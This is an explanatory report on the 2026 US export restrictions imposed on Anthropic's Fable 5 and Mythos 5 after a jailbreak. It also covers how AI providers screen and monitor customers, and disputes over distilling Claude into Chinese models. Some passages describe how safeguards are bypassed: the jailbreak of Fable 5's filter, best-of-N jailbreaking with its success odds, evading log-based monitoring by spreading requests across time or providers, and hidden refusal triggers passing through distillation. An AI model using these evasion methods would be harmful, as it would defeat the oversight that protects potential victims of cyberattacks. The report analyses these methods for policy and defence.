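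Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check its comparison. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government has not published its own evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that researchers at that centre have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong.

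The best argument for the government is that officials could not know that Friday whether a wider bypass of Fable 5's filter would follow. Someone had got past part of the filter within three days, and the model behind it was Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. That might justify taking the model down for a few days while experts looked at it. It doesn't explain why the order applied only to foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

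Some observers suspected a motive other than security. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein noted reports that the administration had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. None of this proves that officials invented the security concern, but a public standard for all companies would have made the suspicion easier to answer.

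### The exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic's staff met with officials almost daily after the shutdown. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 when the user was on a list of "trusted partners". The exemption, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

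The department released Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because it was used by a short list of organisations that the department could vet and that could answer for their staff, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The exemption also removed the need to check users' nationality, since a Canadian engineer could use Mythos 5 if their employer was approved.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In the letter, which Reuters saw and The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reported, he listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

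- proactively detect and address security risks in the models;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models; and
- inform the government of any malicious activity.

The department reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The letter also gives no protection to customers, who had no say when the government imposed or lifted the controls.

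Anthropic publicly made more specific promises to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

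Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The government still influenced who could use Mythos 5, even though its order had ended and no licence was legally required. That model returned only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about readmitting its other partners, including foreign ones.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets the Commerce Secretary impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", according to the text on FindLaw. That wording helps the government, because Congress plainly had letters to individual companies in mind. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this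 power before.

However, § 4817(b)(1) applies only to technology that officials have identified under an earlier part of the same section, through an interagency process with a public comment period. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process, in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kessler testified in July that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. This explains how Commerce could act in a day, but not how the two models came to count as identified technology.

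The other provision, § 744.22 of the EAR, doesn't depend on that process. It lets BIS require a licence for particular exports when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for this finding, but reports no known precedent for using the provision against every foreigner.

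The government could answer that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from any country, under any name. This is a reasonable point about hosted services, but it applies equally to a ban on all foreign users, since the same officer could pose as an American.

### What was the export?

Both provisions apply only if something is exported, reexported or transferred. Rozenshtein identified three things the government might have meant to control, and the case for calling each an export differs greatly among them.

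**The weights** are the easiest to treat as controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that letting someone handle them is probably a release, so giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic direct access could be a deemed export. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers, and a control on them would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have shut out foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

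Even here, the government would have had to explain which items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were supposedly required for, because technology has to be for making or using something. Mayer Brown notes that the letter never named those items.

One theory is that a particular answer might itself be technology, for example if it explains how to build a controlled hacking tool. The user obviously receives the answer, so nobody has to argue about whether a release took place. This theory fits the government's actual worry best.

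It fits the order much less well. Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any category of answer, and most of what Fable 5 produced had nothing to do with hacking. The government would have to argue that a total ban was a necessary precaution because Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous answers. That depends on how good the filters were, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review adds that an answer nobody has requested yet is at most something a user might obtain, and BIS has said that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

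The letter seems to have restricted any use of the running model, which is the hardest restriction to defend. BIS said in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and a Fable 5 user sees text, never the model's weights, code or design. BIS's opinions on cloud computing also weigh against the restriction, as does the House's January vote to give BIS power over remote access.

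### Does distillation turn access into release?

The government's strongest reply is that if customers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation, then selling those answers gradually hands over the technology, whatever happens to the weights. Anthropic would find it awkward to deny this, because it has repeatedly warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models by querying them systematically.

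Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. Programmers write a program as source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, slowly and imperfectly. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a controlled release.

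The comparison is persuasive for foreigners inside the United States but less so for users abroad, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports. Sending a program abroad as object code is still an export of software. For users abroad, Anthropic's better argument is that it sent them no program in any form.

Distillation also takes a very large number of answers. The risk of it might justify limiting how much any one customer can buy, or requiring a licence for customers who seem to be collecting training data, but it is a poor reason to cut off foreign customers who ask only a few questions.

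The EAR's exemption for published software might have given Anthropic another defence, which Harvard Law Review calls plausible. It seems weaker than the others because Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 widely but never let anyone download it.

Other laws would not have given the government an easy alternative. Sanctions cover services, but the Treasury has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter. An executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology covers technology entering the country, not leaving it.

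The government probably had the power to keep foreigners away from the weights, and perhaps to block certain answers. Its power to ban all foreign use looks doubtful. Anthropic obeyed anyway, which is understandable because it risked criminal penalties and had just filed confidentially to go public.

### The lawsuit

On June 23 one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the cutoff in federal court in Washington, in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators. It had built its product around Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because competitors could gain ground during the shutdown that Legion would never recover.

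Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the export control statute and that no existing classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. It also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials that the government could not restrict. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that officials could do the same to OpenAI or anyone else.

The case ended before a judge ruled. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims days after the government rescinded the order. Legion had little left to ask for once it could use the model again. The next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty about whether it has to comply, and the government can again lift the order before a judge rules.

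### What might replace the letters

On June 2, ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had already signed an executive order setting out a different, voluntary process. It invites AI developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials can also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. The order gave security officials 60 days to develop classified tests for deciding which models it covers. It expressly does not create mandatory licensing or approval for new models.

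After June, companies had reason to doubt how voluntary this was. The day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the government had asked it to delay a full release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not use the process.

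BIS could set clearer rules without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it could place models above a published technical threshold in a temporary category of the control list, 0Y521, so that every developer would at least know whether its models were controlled. That would not settle whether using a hosted model is an export. So far BIS has instead kept the option of writing letters to individual companies. WilmerHale found that the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips contains its own new "is-informed" provision, under which BIS can tell individual companies that they need a licence to export specified items.

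Several bills in Congress would give the government direct power over model releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three had become law by December 4.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards.
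- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain unintended actions by their models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A law of this kind would suit the problem of June 2026 better than export control does. A dangerous model is also dangerous when Americans use it, and a rule on whether a company may offer a model at all doesn't require the company to sort users by nationality. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by statute, so the company and its critics in government may disagree less than they appear to.

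A licensing law would need rules for models already in use as well as approval before release. If the person who spoke to Reuters was right, the government had already tested and approved Fable 5 when Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards. The rules would need to set how serious a jailbreak must be before the government can withdraw a model, and how long the company has to fix it first. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a scale for severity. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things, but the government would need its own testers to check that.

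## How do providers control who uses a model and for what?

In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off two models for everyone because it couldn't tell which of its users were American. Withholding a technology works better if the supplier can tell how customers use the product, so it matters how much else providers know about their customers. A provider that screens its customers may be asking any of four questions, each of which needs different evidence.

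| Question | Evidence a provider can use | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the user? | Internet address, payment method | The user connects through a server in another country, or is travelling |
| What is the user's nationality? | Passport, national identity card | The user has two nationalities, or someone else uses the account |
| Who owns the customer? | Company registers, shareholder records | Holding companies hide the owner, or the owner changes |
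| What is the purpose? | The requests, the customer's line of work, permission to test a system | The same request can serve attack or defence |

The June order would have shut out a Chinese citizen working for a German company in Munich, even though both the country and the employer are permitted. Anthropic's ownership rule would shut out a German working in Munich for a Chinese-owned company. Neither a person's citizenship nor their employer's ownership shows whether they plan to use the model for a crime.

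### Countries and owners

The first control is a list of countries. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* includes Afghanistan but not China. Anyone who uses the service from an unlisted country, or offers it to people there, risks losing their account. OpenAI also blocks customers whose payment method comes from an unsupported country.

These checks cost little to run and stop casual users, but they miss anyone who connects through a server in a permitted country and pays with a card from there. They also block some people by mistake. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers may have trouble logging in while travelling, and that the error message can appear even in a supported country.

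A list of countries also misses foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic complained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from places such as China were still using its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Since September 2025 it has refused any organisation controlled from an unsupported region through ownership, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. Anthropic reasoned that governments can compel these owners to share data or help intelligence services, and that the companies might use its models to improve their own.

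Ownership is usually documented, but it can be hard to trace. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Ireland. The Chinese company controls both, but its share of the Irish firm is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Anthropic's wording about control would cover the Irish firm, but a database search for stakes above 50% could miss it, depending on how the search handles indirect ownership. Such a search would also miss an owner with 45% of the shares and the right to appoint the board.

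Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms costs it some business. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions and described the ban as the first of its kind announced by a major American AI company. The ban also shuts out people with harmless purposes, such as an accountant at a European factory that a Chinese company has bought.

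### Identity checks

Some customers also have to prove who they are. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal.

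Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually don't show nationality, so a customer can pass the check without revealing their citizenship. The law firm HSF Kramer noticed that after the June order Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. The change might make a future order easier to obey without a shutdown, but only if Anthropic asks its users for this information.

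An identity check ties an account to a real person, which makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban. It can't show that the same person is still using the account a week later. Honest customers can fail because of a blurry photo or an expired document, and TechRadar reported that some users were worried about what would happen to their data. OpenAI requires a similar check for organisations that want to use its latest models through the API. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected this to help OpenAI block developers from hostile countries and tie each developer to a single organisation.

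Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, proposed "know your customer" checks, like those banks use, for compute rental. Cloud companies would verify customers who rented more than a set amount of computing power, initially enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The government would then bar particular companies of concern, since a ban on whole countries could drive customers to less regulated suppliers.

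The amount of computing power a customer uses is a sensible trigger for customer checks when renting out chips, because only a large customer can train a leading model and cloud companies already measure usage for billing. It works poorly for a hosted model, where giving a dangerous answer may take no more computing power than giving a recipe. Anthropic instead asks for identification when a customer wants certain capabilities, and sometimes as a routine check.

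Heim and Egan also expected some customers to split their work among several cloud companies to stay under the threshold. They suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. AI companies could perhaps use it to recognise someone a competitor has already banned.

### Vetted access for security work

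Checking a customer's identity doesn't reveal what they intend to do. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where a defender testing whether a flaw is real may write the same code as an attacker. AI companies therefore block some of this work for ordinary customers and allow it for those who have shown that it is their job. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

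Since October 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
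| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Each tier requires stronger evidence than the last. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certifications, and a recent report, contract or client reference. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. This is decent evidence that an applicant does security work for a living, but weaker evidence of how any one of its 75 users will use the model.

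Because vetted accounts are also worth stealing, Anthropic requires Red Team customers to use company-controlled devices, run background checks and sign in by a method that resists phishing. OpenAI requires individual members of its Daybreak programme to have a physical security key. Daybreak's Blue tier is for defensive work, and its Red tier, open only to organisations, is for authorised attacks. A large contract doesn't guarantee admission to either tier.

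Even so, OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. Its terms for organisations require applicants to warrant that everything on their form is true, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply.

Access controls also hinder legitimate researchers. A freelance tester can't apply for Anthropic's or OpenAI's offensive tier, however skilled. Anthropic's Red Team reviews currently take more than two weeks because so many firms have applied. Verified defenders in OpenAI's Blue tier get the standard safeguards on the company's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and have to use an older model to get fewer refusals.

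Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised the concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. This matters more for customers abroad because Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. A foreign grid operator that wanted to use this access to test its own network would have to go through that joint review.

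### Releasing a model in stages

Anthropic has used vetting to decide when people get a model as well as who gets it. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In June it added 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* is now available to vetted life scientists and security teams, while the public gets the more heavily filtered Fable 5.2.

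Providers can also share a model's results without giving customers direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a specific result, such as a patch. The customer can't type a request for an exploit, which removes much of the need to judge intent but makes the products less flexible. Intent still matters because an attacker could submit somebody else's code and use the list of flaws. Anthropic intends its own scanner only for code that the customer owns.

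Staged release gives defenders a head start only while nobody else offers a similar model. The benefit also depends on defenders using that time, since finding a flaw early doesn't help until someone fixes it.

### Filters and repeated attempts

Once a customer has an account, filters check the requests and answers. They work well against text that is dangerous no matter who wrote it, but are much worse when whether a request is acceptable depends on something outside the conversation, such as whether a network's owner has agreed to a test. Even approved customers have some permitted work blocked, and Anthropic says it is trying to make this less common.

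A filter that checks each request separately is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will work. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a filter that stops 99% of requests still offers less protection than that figure suggests if nobody notices the repeated attempts.

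### Logs and privacy

A provider can notice repeated attempts only if it keeps records. Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this applies on every platform that sells those models. It also applies to most customers whose contracts for older models promise zero data retention, meaning the provider stores nothing after it answers. By default no employee can read the records. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and they can't alter the log of what they opened.

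Logs can reveal a harmful campaign whose individual requests look innocent. They are less useful against someone who spreads the work beyond the 30-day retention period or across several providers. They also hold sensitive text. A bank or law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will hold their information, and Anthropic found that many customers in regulated industries had trouble using models with data retention.

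In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's promise to keep offering zero retention. The difference has since narrowed because both companies now plan to run automated checks on records the customer controls.

Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), software looks for patterns across a customer's stored requests and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of any problem. OpenAI can act on that signal, but its staff can't read the conversation, so a customer who wants to contest a decision may have to share it with OpenAI. However, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

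Anthropic announced its version in September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The records can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans them and sends warnings to the customer's staff, so Anthropic's employees don't need to look at them. In the meantime, some eligible customers can keep zero retention, although live filters still check their traffic.

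Sending the warning to the customer works well if a criminal has stolen a hospital's login, because the hospital wants to know, but if the customer is the criminal, the warning reveals that the misuse was detected. OpenAI's arrangement seems better in that case because the company receives a signal directly, though it has less information for recognising false alarms. Both systems are safer with customers the provider has already vetted.

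### Customers behind the customer

A provider may not know who its real users are. A company that builds a sales tool on a provider's API sends all its users' requests under its own key, so thousands of people can look like one customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses in June that their foreign employees might be reaching a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents that nobody thought of as AI accounts.

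Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud platforms, and some retained records stay with the cloud company. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of safety flags, so for now Anthropic offers its vetted security access on Bedrock only to organisations it has exempted from retention.

For sensitive uses, the companies mostly control who uses a model by restricting resale. OpenAI's customers may not pass Daybreak on to outsiders or build it into a product. Anthropic will approve a security firm whose own staff use the model and give clients the finished work. It will also consider a defensive product that doesn't let users direct the model, but not yet one that lets them write their own prompts.

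Ordinary access is much easier to resell, and barred customers have used intermediaries to get it. A provider can write the restriction into its contracts, as Anthropic does in its terms for schools, which incorporate its policy on supported regions. Such a contract gives the provider grounds to act against an intermediary but doesn't identify the intermediary's users.

### Suspension and false alarms

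If a provider decides that a customer has broken the rules, it can close the account, though the customer keeps any answers already received. OpenAI's terms for vetted organisations allow it to close accounts without a refund, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw vetted access at its sole discretion. Anthropic lets banned users appeal through an online form.

False alarms are a serious problem when prohibited customers are rare. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people or companies it is not allowed to serve. It has a check that catches 99% of the prohibited accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. The check finds 990 of the 1,000. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,000, which is about 100,000 innocent accounts. The share of flags that are right is

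990 ÷ (990 + 99,999) ≈ 1%

Even at these invented and generous rates, a provider that suspended every flagged account would cut off about a hundred innocent customers for each prohibited one. Having a person review each flag for ten minutes instead would take about 17,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for nine people.

The provider could respond to a flag with a second check, such as asking for a passport. If that check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 980 prohibited accounts and 100 innocent ones would still be flagged, so 91% of the flags would be right. About 100,000 innocent people would still have to show their passports. The two checks' mistakes are also probably related, because someone who has borrowed another person's identity may pass both for the same reason.

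Screening works much better on a smaller group with a higher share of prohibited applicants. If 10,000 organisations apply for a sensitive tier and 100 of them are prohibited, the original check finds 99 of those and wrongly flags about ten others. This supports limiting intrusive checks to customers seeking dangerous capabilities, so that most customers don't face them.

### Comparison with nuclear safeguards

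AI companies can monitor their customers more closely than nuclear suppliers can, but they understand less of what they see. An AI provider can examine every request before answering it, and can refuse. A nuclear fuel supplier cannot monitor a reactor this closely, and inspectors visit only at intervals.

Nuclear inspectors know how many fuel assemblies a reactor should have. If it should have 210 and they count 209, something is wrong, whatever the operator's intentions. AI providers have no equivalent count for a model's answers. A customer who asks how to exploit a software flaw may be trying to repair it. The provider also can't see what the customer does with an answer, such as copying code to another machine and using it there, unless the customer brings it up again.

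The number of customers matters too. Checking 400 power reactors once a year, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, would produce one false alarm every two or three years, which inspectors could investigate thoroughly. A provider with the same error rate and 100 million accounts has to automate most of its decisions.

The IAEA is also separate from the company that sells the fuel and the utility that buys it. AI companies, by contrast, mostly police their own paying customers, and in the newer privacy arrangements the customer does some of the checking. Outside audits of a provider's logs and decisions would make the monitoring more credible, but they would also let more people see private conversations.

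Nuclear inspectors usually have some time to act, because diverted reactor fuel needs more work before it can go into a bomb. An attacker who gets a working exploit from a model may be able to run it minutes later. Logs can help a provider stop a long campaign halfway through, but if one answer is enough to do the damage, the provider has to refuse the request.

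## Can customers rebuild a model from its answers?

The first of the five nuclear conditions is that customers do not learn how to build the technology by using the service. Supplying reactor fuel easily meets this condition. Selling a hosted model's answers is riskier, because a developer can use them to train another model. Anthropic counts more than 200 million exchanges that Chinese AI companies have had with its models for purposes of this kind. How much the companies' own models learned from those exchanges is much harder to establish.

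### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). To make the student better at fixing bugs, for example, the developer collects or writes thousands of prompts containing faulty programs, sends them to the teacher, and saves the answers. It can run the repaired programs and throw away those that still fail. It then adjusts the student's weights so that the student is more likely to give the teacher's answers to the same prompts.

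AI companies routinely use distillation on their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers using it to compress a large model into a small one, merge several specialised models, and restore skills lost in fine-tuning.

A developer that owns the teacher can use more than its text. Before producing each token, a model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 of them. Call the teacher's probabilities p and the student's q. For a prompt x and an answer y, training with the full probabilities means minimising

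L_full = − Σ_t Σ_v p(v | x, y_<t) · log q(v | x, y_<t)

where t runs over the positions in the answer, v runs over the vocabulary, and y_<t is the answer up to that point. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at every position. An outside customer usually gets only the text, so it has to minimise

L_text = − Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_<t)

which counts only the token the teacher actually produced.

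Suppose the teacher is completing "Tomorrow will be" and gives "sunny" 50%, "cloudy" 30% and "wet" 15%. A student trained on the full probabilities learns from all three at once. The text might contain only "sunny", which doesn't show whether "cloudy" was a close second or absurd. If the customer asked the same question often enough, the average of L_text would approach L_full, but measuring the 30% to within about three percentage points would take roughly 230 answers for this one position in one sentence.

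*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compared what student models learned from a teacher model's text and from its probabilities. When teachers were trained to refuse requests containing a hidden trigger, students picked up the habit only weakly from text but substantially more from probabilities. Knowledge of test questions passed through both. Every student improved on GPQA, a science test, after learning from a teacher trained on the test's questions, even when the student saw only number sequences the teacher had generated. A provider therefore can't be sure of withholding a skill just by keeping that subject out of its answers.

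### Copying abilities without copying weights

Distillation doesn't recover the teacher's weights, no matter how well the student imitates the teacher. The student has its own weights, and often a different size and design.

Researchers have recovered a small part of some models' weights by another method. At the end of its calculation, a model multiplies a list of perhaps several thousand internal numbers by a large matrix, the projection layer, to get a score for every token. Because so many scores come from a much shorter list, they follow a pattern that linear algebra can detect. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and others used carefully chosen API queries to extract this layer from commercial models. The same algebra doesn't uncover the many layers before it. *DistillGuard* (2026), which evaluates defences against distillation, treats the 2024 work as a separate problem.

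A distilled model therefore resembles the teacher on the tasks it copied and may be much worse on others. That could be enough for a competitor that wants a good coding model.

### What the American companies allege

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI complained to the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

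Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mainly to extract its abilities in reasoning, coding and tool use. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

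The figures in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much larger. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, for use in training its Qwen models. It also described campaigns by Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad) and Xiaomi.

Some of these exchanges were not written as training questions. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as if their models had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Another company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Buying transcripts lets a developer learn from a hosted model without being its customer.

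Anthropic has not published the account records behind these claims. Its reports are detailed, and OpenAI has described similar activity on its own systems, so it seems very likely that large-scale collection took place. Outsiders have less evidence about who was responsible for each campaign. Both companies also compete with the firms they accuse.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegation, as Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) noted. When American officials raised distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI's terms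 generally forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on July 16. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable to help develop K3. Some experts doubted whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because so little time had passed between the two releases (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

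The June shutdown shortened the time further, leaving Moonshot at most about 19 days to use Fable 5 before unveiling K3. That is enough time to collect many answers and fine-tune a nearly finished model, but pre-training alone takes weeks or months. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers late in K3's development, but it can't have built the whole model from them.

Moonshot had rejected the rumours the day before Kratsios spoke. Li Yutong (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reported that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and attributed its improvement to original changes in its architecture. The article also says that Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and had criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

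Researchers complained that Kratsios's claim lacked evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They asserted that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, and that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' AI development.

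This advisory may be wrong about which models the companies targeted. Anthropic's report from the same month describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at its Opus models, and names Fable only as a target that Zhipu gave up on. The agencies may have had other information. But they also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, and OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. The entry might refer to later versions of V3, but the original R1 could not have been trained on GPT-5's answers.

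K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, which provides some independent evidence. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that K3 did so in a significant share of its answers.

However, very little training can teach a model to call itself by another model's name. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports fine-tuning open models on other models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing any answer that named a model or a company. The tuned models often began calling themselves GPT or Claude anyway. If K3 calls itself Claude, its developers probably trained it on some of Claude's text, but it might have learned only a manner of speaking from that text.

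Researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and other organisations found that, for certain prompts, K3's output was strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Thinking Machines' Inkling and a DeepSeek model did not resemble Opus in this way, which makes it less likely that all good models reason alike. But the researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation", as The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reported.

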